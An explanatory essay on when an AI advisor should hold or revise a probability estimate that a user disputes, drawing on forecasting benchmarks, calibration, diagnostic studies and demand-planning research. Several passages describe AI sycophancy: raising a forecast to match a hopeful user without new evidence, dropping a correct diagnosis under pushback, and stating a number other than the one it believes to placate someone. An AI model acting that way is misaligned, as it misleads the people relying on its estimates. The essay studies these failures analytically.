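# When an AI advisor should keep its numerical estimate despite a user's disagreement

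## The problem and the terms it needs

People ask AI systems for numerical estimates, such as the chance that a bid will win or how many litres of paint a hall will need. They can compare the estimate with the outcome later, but they often disagree with it before then. The AI system (the advisor) must then decide whether to keep or change its estimate when neither side can check the answer.

Suppose a small manufacturer is waiting for a container of parts due on Friday. The advisor estimates a 30% chance that the shipment will arrive late. The user says the chance is closer to 70%.

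The advisor could keep its estimate of 30%, move partway to perhaps 45%, adopt the user's 70%, or ask what the user knows. Each of these is right for only some users.

Holding the estimate is right if the user's 70% comes from annoyance at last month's late delivery, which the advisor has already counted in the carrier's record, but wrong if the port has just called to say that the ship has not docked. Moving partway suits a user who has received forty containers through this port and knows it in ways that are hard to put into words, but it makes a sound estimate worse if the user is only guessing. Adopting the user's figure makes sense when the user's own log of this carrier on this route shows 70% and the advisor had only an industry average. It can fail even when the user is right about the direction, because after the port's call even 70% may be much too low.

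Asking the user for their reasons is often the safe choice, but it takes a turn of the conversation, and it is a poor reply to someone who has already given them all or who has five minutes left to book a backup supplier. Once the user has answered, the advisor must still decide whether to keep or change its estimate.

The advisor's response should therefore depend on the user's reasons for saying 70% and on how well supported its own estimate of 30% was. If it gives way to a mistaken objection, the manufacturer may pay for air freight it did not need, and if it ignores a sound one, a production line may stop. Which error is worse depends on the price of air freight and the cost of a stopped line.

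### Why it matters that someone can check the answer

Here, an estimate is a probability or quantity that someone can later compare with an outcome or a verified answer. For example, the probability that the container will arrive by Friday can be compared with whether it did. *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?* (Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar line between verifiable positions, such as factual claims, and subjective ones, such as preferences and values. If the user and the advisor disagree about whether the parts are ugly, or whether it would be wrong to drop a loyal supplier, no delivery will settle the matter. Moral questions may have right answers, but there is no verified answer to compare with the advisor's view. It is then hard to tell whether an advisor that kept its view was firm or just stubborn.

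*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests a language model's probabilities without needing to know what happened. It asks the model how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred and if it did not, and how likely the outcome is given the evidence. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability, determines what the last figure should be given the others. If the model's answer differs, its probabilities are inconsistent with each other. This tests only coherence, so an advisor could pass by starting with an absurd estimate and revising it correctly. With shipments, we can also check how accurate the estimates were.

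The outcome of one shipment can't show which estimate was better. If 30% is a sound forecast, the event will still happen three times in ten, and each time the user who said 70% will seem to have known better. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) begins by distinguishing good decisions from good outcomes, and the same distinction applies to estimates. Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can properly change our beliefs about probabilities, but only across a sequence of similar cases. For example, someone can learn about the share of red cards in a deck by drawing cards, but not if they already know it is an ordinary deck and put each card back.

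A user who wonders whether 30% was right is in the same position as the person with the unknown deck. The late container is weak evidence against the figure. Suppose 30% is the true rate for shipments of this kind. After one shipment, a forecast of 70% has a 0.3 probability of looking better than 30%. After ten independent shipments, it looks better only if six or more were late, which has a probability of about 0.05. We can therefore judge firmness about estimates by results, but only when there are many of them.

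Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) argue in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* that we should judge a model's change of answer by the support available at the time, whether or not the new answer proves correct, because credible evidence can point the wrong way and an unsupported assertion can happen to be true. That seems right for a single revision. Outcomes can still help us judge how an advisor revises its estimates across hundreds of shipments. If its revised estimates do worse than its original ones over a long run, it is probably misjudging what counts as a good reason to revise.

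### Calibration and the Brier score

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Dawid gives the usual illustration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982): of all the events to which a well-calibrated forecaster assigns 30%, about 30% occur in the long run. The idea also applies to quantities stated as ranges. If an advisor is 75% sure of each range it gives, three quarters of the ranges should contain the true value.

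Calibration alone does not make forecasts good, as Dawid points out. A weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every day is well calibrated. Likewise, if 30% of containers arrive late, an advisor that answers "30%" to everybody is perfectly calibrated, but its answer doesn't help a customer whose ship is in a typhoon.

The Brier score also rewards telling one case from another. It is the mean squared difference between stated probabilities and outcomes, with 1 for an event that happened and 0 for one that did not. Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who says 50% every time scores 0.25. Imagine that the advisor and the user had already disagreed about three earlier shipments:

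| Earlier shipment | Advisor's chance of lateness | User's chance of lateness | Outcome | Advisor's squared error | User's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40% | 70% | on time (0) | 0.16 | 0.49 |
| B | 80% | 90% | late (1) | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| C | 10% | 40% | on time (0) | 0.01 | 0.16 |
| Brier score (mean) | | | | 0.07 | 0.22 |

The user did better than the advisor on shipment B but clearly worse overall. We can also roughly check calibration by comparing how many late shipments each of them expected with how many were late. The advisor's three probabilities add up to 1.3 expected late shipments and the user's add up to 2.0, while one shipment was late. Three cases are far too few to establish anyone's calibration, but the same calculation works for larger samples.

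Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, introduced the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives twice the modern figure. In his example of ten forecasts, it rained three times. The actual forecasts scored 0.19 (0.095 on the modern scale), while a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42 (now 0.21). The second forecaster would have been perfectly calibrated, but the actual forecasts scored better because they gave higher chances of rain when it did rain.

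Brier wanted a score that would not tempt forecasters to state something other than what they believed. A line of algebra shows that he found one. If the true chance of an event is p and the advisor states q, the expected score is

p(1 − p) + (q − p)².

The advisor cannot change the first term, which reflects the uncertainty of the event. The second term is the penalty for stating the wrong number, and it is zero only when q equals p. If the true chance of lateness is 30%, an advisor that says 30% expects a score of 0.21. Compromising at 50% raises the expected score to 0.25, and adopting the user's 70% raises it to 0.37. An advisor that keeps its estimate of 30% when the true chance is 70% also expects 0.37. The score penalizes the two errors equally, even where they cost the manufacturer different amounts.

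### Kinds of objection and kinds of error

A bare objection is disagreement that gives no fact or argument. "Are you sure?" is a bare objection, and so is "nearer 70%", because it gives a different number but no reason for it. An evidence-bearing objection supplies a fact, source or argument relevant to the estimate, such as that dockworkers at the port voted this morning to strike from Thursday. If the advisor's 30% does not reflect the vote, the user has private information, meaning something relevant that the user knows and the estimate leaves out.

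This sorts objections by what the user states, which is an imperfect guide to their value as evidence. The user may have read about the strike but not thought to mention it, and a stated fact may be false or already part of the estimate.

Sycophancy is giving a user's stated view more weight than the evidence behind it warrants. For example, an advisor gives a candidate a 40% chance of winning an election. The user, a supporter, says it must be more like 60%, and the advisor raises its estimate to 58% although no new poll has appeared. Researchers also use the word much more broadly. Ye and colleagues reviewed 70 papers and found it applied to excessive praise and withholding criticism as well as agreement with false claims. The narrow sense is the useful one for numerical estimates. It is close to Shapira and colleagues' description of factual sycophancy as a failure in the otherwise useful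 process of revising answers in light of new information.

Under the narrow definition, a shift can be sycophantic even when the user turns out to be right. The jump to 58% was sycophantic even if the candidate wins. The definition also leaves room for legitimate moves towards the user. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) likewise accepts that a shift in response to new evidence can be appropriate. Atwell and colleagues go further and argue that the user's opinion is itself evidence. This is plausible, since a 70% estimate from a freight agent with twenty years' experience should carry some weight even before the agent gives reasons. How much weight depends on the arithmetic of updating. To separate learning from deference, they give the model the same opinion from an unnamed third party and, separately, from the user. They measure sycophancy as any extra movement in the user's case.

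*Pander Score* (2026) offers a continuous measure of how far the probability expressed in a model's answer rises and falls with the user's apparent stance while the proposition stays the same. This suits numerical estimates because it captures a shift from 30% to 45%, which a count of reversed answers would miss. But a model should be insensitive to the user's stance only when that stance carries no information, and the freight agent's stance carries some.

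The remaining two terms describe results. A false reversal occurs when an advisor abandons a correct answer, or makes a good estimate worse, after a mistaken objection. For example, an advisor reads a patient's symptoms and estimates an 80% chance of appendicitis. The patient insists that it is only something they ate, the advisor lowers the estimate to 20%, and the surgeon finds an inflamed appendix. When Ye and colleagues asked 106 experts to rate how sycophantic 24 behaviours were, the experts gave the highest rating to changing from a correct to an incorrect position after pushback.

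A missed correction occurs when an advisor keeps a wrong answer or poor estimate after a sound objection. For example, an advisor estimates that a hall needs 120 litres of paint, the user points out that a third of the wall area is glass, and the advisor repeats 120 when the correct answer is 80.

Other papers use related terms. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) reports a "cave rate" for right answers that turn wrong when challenged, and a "correction rate" for wrong answers that turn right. Missed corrections are the wrong answers that stay wrong after the user gives good reasons to change them. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) pairs sycophancy with "stubbornness", by which it means keeping an original answer despite a supplied text that is deliberately contrary to fact. This tests whether a model follows the information it is given, not whether it corrects its own mistakes.

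Sycophancy and false reversal often occur together, but either can occur without the other. If the user shows the advisor a convincing but forged notice from the port and the advisor raises its estimate, it may have made a false reversal without being sycophantic. If the advisor adopts 70% merely because the user said so, and 70% happens to be the better figure, it has been sycophantic without making a false reversal.

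### The number, the question and the decision

So far, the user and the advisor have had the same event in mind and given it different probabilities. But a user who says "that's wrong" may be disputing something other than the probability.

The user may have a different question in mind. The advisor may count a shipment as late if it arrives after Friday, while the user counts it as late if it misses the Friday morning shift. Then 30% and 70% could both be right. Weather forecasts are the standard example. In *A 30% Chance of Rain Tomorrow* (2005), Gigerenzer, Hertwig and colleagues asked people in five cities what the phrase in the title means. Meteorologists mean that some rain falls on three out of ten days like tomorrow. New York was the only city where a majority chose this reading. In Amsterdam, Athens, Berlin and Milan, the most common reading was that it will rain for 30% of the time,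 and others thought it will rain in 30% of the region. Someone who reads the forecast in either of these ways expects rain for certain, and could argue with the forecaster without disagreeing about the weather. Gigerenzer and colleagues recommend stating the class of events to which the probability refers. For the advisor, this means explaining what "late" covers before defending any figure.

The dispute may also be about the decision. A user who says "Thirty per cent is far too high to ignore" has accepted the 30% and is saying what to do about it, although the remark sounds like a complaint about the estimate. Suppose that standby parts cost £1,000 and would fully prevent a stoppage costing £10,000. Buying them pays on average whenever the chance of lateness exceeds 10%, so the manufacturer should buy them at either 30% or 70%, and the disagreement over the number doesn't affect the decision.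 If the parts cost £5,000, the threshold rises to 50%, which lies between the two estimates, so the decision depends on whose estimate is right. A user may also have good reasons to act differently at the same probability, such as a customer they must not let down, and who decides is a separate question from whose estimate is better.

Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguishes a forecast's consistency with the forecaster's own judgement, its quality (how well it matches what happens) and its value to the people who use it. An advisor that believes 30% but says 50% to placate the user fails on consistency, whatever happens on Friday. *Forecasting, planning and goals*, a chapter of an online textbook from OTexts, separates a forecast from a goal (what one would like to happen) and a plan (a response to forecasts and goals). If the manufacturer objects that the contract allows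 at most 5% of deliveries to be late, it is citing a goal. That may be an excellent reason to change carriers, but it gives the advisor no reason to lower the 30% estimate.

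## Whose estimates are more accurate to begin with

Suppose the manufacturer really disputes the 30%, and means the same thing by "late" as the advisor does. Before weighing the objection, the advisor needs to know how accurate its own estimates and those of similar users usually are on this kind of question. An unexplained "nearer 70%" is weak evidence if similar advisors regularly predict delays better than shipping managers do, but a good reason to recheck the estimate if the managers are regularly more accurate.

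### Experts against formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl asked how best to use information about a person to predict an outcome, such as whether a student will pass a course or a prisoner will break parole. A clinician can weigh the facts in their head, or a formula can combine them by a fixed rule, for example by adding up points for age, previous offences and unemployment. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinician or better.

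Grove, Zald and colleagues pooled 136 studies comparing human predictions with those of formulas in *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000). On average, the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The formula was substantially better in 33–47% of the studies and the human in 6–16%, depending on the analysis. The rest showed little difference. Experienced judges fared no better against the formulas than inexperienced ones.

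Experts often matched the formula but seldom beat it. A formula weighs the same facts in the same way every time, usually with weights that fit past outcomes. A language model's answer can change with the wording of the question, and nobody fitted the model to this carrier's deliveries. The findings of Meehl and Grove fairly directly support a late rate that the advisor calculates from the manufacturer's delivery log. They don't give the same support to an estimate of 30% based on general reading about ports, so for that we have to look at how accurate language models' own estimates have been.

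### Forecasting

The main public comparison is ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute. Its questions are about events that have not happened yet, so the answers cannot have been in any model's training data, as the research group Epoch AI points out. Half are "dataset" questions, which a program generates from public data series such as share prices and economic statistics. The other half are "market" questions, taken from prediction markets and forecasting sites. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract that pays $1 and trades at 45 cents implies a probability of about 45%. For each market question, ForecastBench shows forecasters the market price or the site's crowd forecast from ten days before their forecasts are due.

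The people and the AI systems have answered different questions, and an unadjusted Brier score would favour whoever had the easier ones. ForecastBench therefore adjusts for difficulty. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) explains that, for market questions on the main leaderboard, the benchmark subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. If the market's probability is 90% and the event happens, the market's error is 0.01. A forecaster who said 80% has an error of 0.04 and an adjusted score of 0.03. If the market's probability had been 50%, its error would have been 0.25, and the same forecaster would have scored −0.21. Zero means matching the market, and a negative score means beating it. For dataset questions, the benchmark estimates difficulty from how other forecasters did. It then converts the result to an index on which 100 is perfect and 50 is the score for always forecasting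 50%.

In January 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters, Tetlock's term for people with exceptional forecasting records, still led the best AI systems by 0.017 Brier points. They projected that the gap would close in November. Ahead of that projection, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, from July 2026, lists systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind whose accuracy is statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters. For Cassi's system, the p-value was 0.41, meaning that if the two were equally good, luck alone would produce a gap at least as large as the one observed about 41% of the time. For the other systems, it was about 0.15. The tests did not detect a difference, but this does not show that there is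 none.

The Forecasting Research Institute cautions that it last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, so the comparison rests on an extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time. It also cautions that many of the confidence intervals overlap substantially, which fits parity better than an AI lead. The institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026 but seems not to have published the results by early December. On 19 November, after talking to people at the institute, Alexander (2026) still cited the July post in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* as evidence of parity.

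Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected within days in *Not So Fast*. It said the 2024 superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and revise as news comes in. It also argued that some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really dataset questions. The company has an obvious interest in the answer, but its point about the old human forecasts is sound, and the institute concedes it.

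Metaculus, a forecasting site, runs a live contest that avoids this problem. According to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*, ten professional forecasters in early 2026 had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts, which Metaculus hid from the bots. The professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 1.25 points per question over 99 questions. On a yes-or-no question, a forecaster would trail the professionals by about that much after giving the actual outcome a probability 1% lower than theirs, such as 29.6% instead of 30%. The margin was well within what chance could produce. In the second quarter of 2025, it had been 20 points. In the newest results, Wilson's (2026) *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, the professionals were ahead by 0.26 points, which is again no clear lead.

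At the top, then, neither side has a clear advantage. But the manufacturer is probably not a superforecaster, and the advisor may not be a specialised forecasting system. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, gives ForecastBench scores for the more usual pairing as well:

| Forecaster | ForecastBench index | Approximate Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 68.9 | 0.097 |
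| Best specialised AI systems | 68.8 | 0.097 |
| Ordinary people | 62.8 | 0.138 |
| Language models without special tuning | just over 61 | 0.15 |

On these figures, a specialised system should be much more accurate than an ordinary user to begin with, but a plain chatbot should not. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of Metaculus's research, notes that the median member of the public had fallen to 22nd place on ForecastBench by October 2025, behind many language models. The human figures may also overstate a single user's accuracy. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* pointed out that the superforecaster benchmark is the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than any one of its members.

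### When the user cites a market price

If the advisor gives a candidate a 30% chance of winning an election and the user replies that a prediction market has it at 45%, that is a much stronger objection than the user's own hunch. Dominus tested 527 ForecastBench entrants, almost all of them AI systems, against the market. Of these, 442 were significantly less accurate than the market price, and none was demonstrably more accurate after Dominus corrected for the number of tests. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

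The test was a little harsh because it scored forecasters against a price ten days newer than the one in their prompts. Even so, three quarters of the systems on the leaderboard scored no better than if they had copied the older price.

ForecastBench also runs its own models on the same market questions with and without the market price. Dominus reports that without the price they score 51.5 on the index, barely above the score of 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they score 68.1, but repeating it unchanged would have scored about 71. These models have no access to news, so the result is a warning especially for an advisor that cannot search.

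An advisor that had not seen the price should therefore usually treat 45% as a better starting point than its own 30%. It should first check that the market covers the same question, with the same deadline and settlement rules, and that the price is recent and based on more than a handful of trades. If it still prefers 30%, it should be able to name something the traders have probably missed. According to Bastani and colleagues, Cassi's system has a similar check, in which a language model reviews any forecast that differs a lot from the market price and may adjust it, and this improved the system's Brier score by nearly 0.01.

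Markets are not always right. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions in which collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but were systematically biased in some important areas. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, futures prices swung towards a halt in Federal Reserve interest rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and Good Judgment reports that they were right. The company's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compares its forecasters with the prediction market Polymarket on 16 US Senate races. The forecasters scored 0.086 and Polymarket 0.101, where lower is better, assuming a Democratic win in Alaska, which was still undecided. However, the races were all held on one night, so they are not 16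 independent tests, and Good Judgment, which sells the forecasts, did the scoring.

An advisor can more reasonably disagree with a market price near 50% than with one near 0% or 100%. Dominus found that the average forecaster's accuracy compared best with the market's where the market was least certain.

### Diagnosis

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) compared physicians with GPT-4 on cases with known answers. They gave 50 physicians up to six vignettes, each a written summary of a patient's history, examination and test results. Half of the physicians could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources. Graders marked their lists of possible diagnoses, their reasoning and their proposed next steps. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points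 higher than the physicians without it, although with so few cases the plausible range was 2 to 30 points.

Later studies found that physicians gained more from the model. *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025) used 302 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and counted how often the right diagnosis appeared in a list of ten. In *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett and colleagues, 2025), the physician and the AI each diagnosed the case independently, and the AI then set out where they agreed and disagreed.

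In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician* (2024, revised 2025), Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues used real cases as well as vignettes. They asked OpenAI's o1 model and two senior physicians to diagnose 76 emergency patients from their records, using only what the hospital knew when each patient arrived.

| Study | Clinicians | Clinicians alone | Clinicians with the model | Model alone |
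|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | 50 | 74% | 76% | about 90% |
| McDuff and colleagues | 20 | 36% | 52% | 59% |
| Everett and colleagues | 70 | 75% | 82–85% | 90% |
| Brodeur and colleagues | 2 | 50% and 55% | not tested | 67% |

The percentages measure different things, so they are comparable only within a row. "Alone" means without the model, and some of these clinicians could still use ordinary reference sources. The model scored highest in every row, although in Everett and colleagues' trial its lead over the physicians who worked with it was not statistically significant. Developers have since replaced all of these models with stronger ones. When an AI advisor and a typical physician have the same written facts, the advisor can therefore reasonably start with more confidence in its own diagnosis than in the physician's.

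In a real consultation, however, someone has to gather the facts first. The writer of a vignette has already examined the patient, decided which details matter and put them into medical language. Vignettes also tend to feature serious or unusual diseases with a definite diagnosis, while family doctors mostly see minor complaints that clear up without one.

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios to act on. When the researchers entered the scenarios directly, language models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. Participants who consulted the same models did so in less than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. Many of those consulting the models had given them incomplete information. The 94.9% figure is therefore no reason to dismiss a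 patient's objection that the advisor has misunderstood the symptoms.

In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), Korom and colleagues studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi and found that clinicians who had an AI tool checking their work made 16% fewer diagnostic errors. Because the study measured the clinician and the tool together, it doesn't show which of them to believe when they disagree.

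The studies in the table also provide little evidence about whether a model's probabilities are accurate. They mostly score a model on whether it names the right disease, and a model could do that reliably while giving an 80% probability to conditions that are present half the time. The studies also didn't test the model with people arguing against it, and such arguments can change its diagnosis.

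### Choosing a comparison when records are thin

A forecaster who is more accurate on average can still be wrong about a particular question. In the spring contest, Metaculus found that the professionals did better than the bots on 64% of the questions, and the bots did better on about a third. The advisor should use track records to decide how much evidence to require before changing its estimate. The user may have that evidence, most obviously when they know something the advisor does not.

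The advisor also has to decide which record to use. A reference class is the set of past cases that someone treats as similar to the present one. A narrow class resembles the present case more closely but contains fewer examples. Suppose that 30% of this carrier's last 200 shipments were late, but four out of six were late on this route. The advisor could reasonably blend the two figures. It might count the carrier's general record as ten shipments, three of them late, and add the six from this route, which gives 7 late out of 16, or 44%. If routes differ a great deal, the general record should get less weight, and counting it as two shipments gives 58%. The choice of weight is a judgement, and the user can see what to dispute if the advisor states it.

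A workable procedure for the advisor is this:

1. Define the event and its deadline, then find the narrowest class with a useful number of cases and a broader class to steady it.
2. Look for past cases on which both the advisor and the user gave estimates, and compare their Brier scores. Three shipments, as in the earlier example, are only a hint.
3. If there are no shared cases, use results for the most similar forecasters and questions. An advisor that can't search should not borrow the record of a specialised system that can, and a freight agent is not an average member of the public.
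4. Trust the borrowed record less the more the question differs from those behind it.

Step 4 matters because skill on one kind of question does not always carry over to another. Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year ago, they did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Good human forecasters also do worse on some topics. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than AI experts did. But AI forecasters seem well suited to questions where extensive reading helps. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, describes its system interpreting election results in Amharic from official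 Ethiopian documents.

If there is no relevant record of past estimates, the manufacturer may still be able to build one from a log of old shipments, by hiding the outcomes and having the user and the advisor each estimate the chance that each shipment was late. A private log works well because the advisor is unlikely to have seen the outcomes. Tests on past public events are less trustworthy, and *AI forecasting in 2026* discounts several claims of superforecaster-level accuracy because the systems might have had access to the outcomes. The user may partly remember how the old shipments turned out, so shipments that a colleague handled make a fairer test.

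If there is no log, or no time to check it, neither side's estimate should be presumed more accurate. The advisor can give the late rate for the closest class it has data on, with a wide range, and say that nobody has tested its estimates on this route. It can also check whether the decision would be the same at both ends of that range, as it was with the £1,000 standby parts. It should record both estimates and the outcome, so that there is at least one result to consult in the next disagreement.

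## When a user knows something the advisor does not

A user with a poor forecasting record can still improve an excellent forecaster's estimate. The manufacturer may usually be worse than the advisor at predicting late shipments, but be the only one who knows that the port called this morning.

A user can also help without knowing any extra facts, if their errors differ from the advisor's. Suppose a hall needs 120 litres of paint, and the advisor estimates 130 and the user 100. The average, 115, is closer than either estimate because one was too high and the other too low. If the user had said 140, their error would have been the same size, but the average would have been 135, which is worse than the advisor's own estimate.

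### The broken leg

Meehl, who found that clinicians seldom beat formulas, also gave the standard example of when to overrule a formula. Suppose a formula predicts from a man's habits that he is 90% likely to go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should reject the prediction even if the formula is a good one, because broken legs are so rare that its builder had no reason to include them.

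The example is convincing because the observer can be almost certain of the fact, and the fact almost determines the outcome. Most objections are weaker. The formula also leaves out whether he looked tired at lunch, but that is weak evidence because tired people often go to the cinema.

Meehl worried that people would treat too many facts as broken legs. Suppose the formula predicts a cinema visit on 100 evenings and is right on 90 of them. On two of the other ten, something as decisive as a broken leg kept the man at home. If an observer overrules the formula only on those two evenings, the score rises to 92. If she also overrules it on 18 other evenings for reasons that turn out to be irrelevant, she will be wrong on about 16 of them, and the score will fall to about 77. Overruling yes-or-no predictions improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right.

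Grove and Meehl (1996) point out in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that in most of the 136 studies Grove's team pooled, the clinicians had all the information the formula used and more. The formula never had more information than the clinicians. Clinicians therefore usually had the chance to notice important facts the formula missed, yet they rarely predicted better than it did.

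In one of these studies, from 1943, college counsellors and a formula each predicted the grades of new students. The formula used only an aptitude test and the student's high school record. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page background form and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

These comparisons score clinicians on all their cases together, so many poor overrides could hide a few excellent ones. To judge the overrides, we need the formula's figure, the person's revised figure and the outcome for each case. Companies that forecast their own sales record all three.

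### When planners overrule the computer

In a typical company, software forecasts each product's sales from its past sales. Demand planners then change some of the forecasts, often in a meeting with colleagues from sales, marketing and production. They may know, for example, about a promotion next month that the software has not taken into account.

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) uses more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. In three of the companies, planners' changes to the forecasts improved accuracy on average. Larger changes tended to help, while smaller ones often reduced accuracy. Downward changes were much more likely to help than upward ones.

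The companies were three manufacturers and a retailer. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2006), in *Producing more efficient demand forecasts*, give the errors before and after the planners' changes, as percentages of actual sales:

| Planners' change | Median error before | Median error after | Mean error before | Mean error after | Changes in the wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturers, upward | 20% | 18% | 29% | 40% | 34% |
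| Manufacturers, downward | 21% | 16% | 47% | 27% | 28% |
| Retailer, upward | 21% | 43% | 32% | 65% | 51% |
| Retailer, downward | 25% | 21% | 41% | 29% | 21% |

A change in the wrong direction, such as when the planner raises a forecast from 600 to 650 and the company then sells 580, always makes the forecast worse. About a third of the manufacturers' upward changes were in the wrong direction, and another third were in the right direction but too large.

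The manufacturers' upward changes reduced the median error but raised the mean, because some of the new forecasts were much too high. Percentage errors exaggerate this problem, since a forecast can be 300% too high but never more than 100% too low. Downward changes were also less likely to be in the wrong direction, a comparison that this asymmetry doesn't affect.

The retailer's upward changes look terrible as sales forecasts, but Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, found that its planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand. If the software forecast sales of 500, a planner might enter 550 to avoid running out. That may be a sensible amount to stock, but it is a poor forecast of sales. An advisor could mistake a user's safety margin for a correction to its estimate.

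*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) later analysed about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. The planners' changes typically improved accuracy for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward changes were again more likely to reduce accuracy, while downward changes usually improved it, especially when they were large.

Fildes and colleagues also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of relevant information that the software lacked. The planners seemed to respond to irrelevant or less useful cues instead. Fildes and Goodwin (2024) note in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt a change. A user who distrusts the advisor's 30% because its last estimate was badly wrong is reacting similarly. One bad miss is a reason to check the method, but it gives little indication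 of whether the next estimate will be too high or too low.

### Do these patterns apply to an AI advisor?

Fildes and Goodwin suggest that large changes did better because senior managers will notice if one goes wrong, so a planner needs a good reason to make it, such as reliable news of a major event. They believe many small changes were hedges based on unreliable information, or tweaks to show that the planner was doing their job. The researchers inferred this from the size of the changes and did not assess the reasons behind them, but the explanation fits the manufacturers' data. Planners were right about the direction in 55% of the smaller upward changes and 74% of the larger ones. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%.

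A user talking to an AI advisor needs no such nerve. They can type "95%" as easily as "35%", and usually nobody will ask them about it later. The size of their objection should therefore count for much less than it did in the companies. It should count for more if the user, like a planner, has to sign off the figure and answer for it.

Downward changes probably did better because planners and their colleagues in sales hope that a promotion will work, so they raise the forecast too readily. They have no such motive to lower it. Fildes and Goodwin calculate that the manufacturers' changes reduced the mean error by 3.6 percentage points, and would have reduced it by more than 20 if the planners had made only downward changes.

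An advisor should consider whether the user would like the new number to be true, not whether it is lower. A manufacturer who raises the chance of a late delivery from 30% to 70% is giving a higher number, but an unwelcome one. The supporter who wants a higher chance for their candidate is being hopeful, and so is the patient who insists that food, not appendicitis, is causing their symptoms. It seems reasonable to ask for better evidence from the supporter and the patient than from the manufacturer. But this is an inference from evidence about professional planners, and it can easily fail. An anxious patient may exaggerate a danger, and a manager who wants a budget for air freight has a motive to predict delays.

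The planners were also correcting fairly simple software that used only past sales. At the retailer, the software was less accurate than a forecast that repeated the last period's sales. Some of the planners' successful changes may therefore have corrected obvious faults in the software without using any private information. An advisor that can search the news may already have accounted for the dock strike, which leaves the user less to add, but a search won't find this morning's phone call from the port.

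### When two judgements beat the better one

Combining two parties' judgements can give a more accurate result than using the better party's judgement alone if the parties are similarly accurate and tend to be wrong about different cases. If one party is much more accurate, or they share most of their mistakes, the combined judgement is often worse than the better party's own.

A simple procedure from Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *The hybrid confirmation tree*, shows how this works for yes-or-no questions:

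1. A person and a machine each answer without seeing the other's answer.
2. If they agree, that is the final answer.
3. If they disagree, a second person answers, and that answer is final.

Suppose each person is right with probability h and the machine with probability m, and that their mistakes are independent. The final answer is right if the first person and the machine are both right, or if exactly one of them is right and the second person sides with that one. The probability of a right answer is therefore

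hm + h²(1 − m) + hm(1 − h).

If two people are each right 70% of the time, a machine is right 80% of the time, and their errors are independent, a majority vote of the three is right 82.6% of the time. Adding the two less accurate people therefore improves on the machine alone. The vote is also more accurate than a majority vote of three people, which would be right 78.4% of the time.

If the machine is right 90% of the time, however, the procedure is right only 86.8% of the time, so it would be better to keep the machine's answer. The procedure changes that answer only when both people disagree with it. Two independent people who are each right 70% of the time are right about 84% of the time when they agree, so they should overrule a machine that is right 80% of the time but not one that is right 90%.

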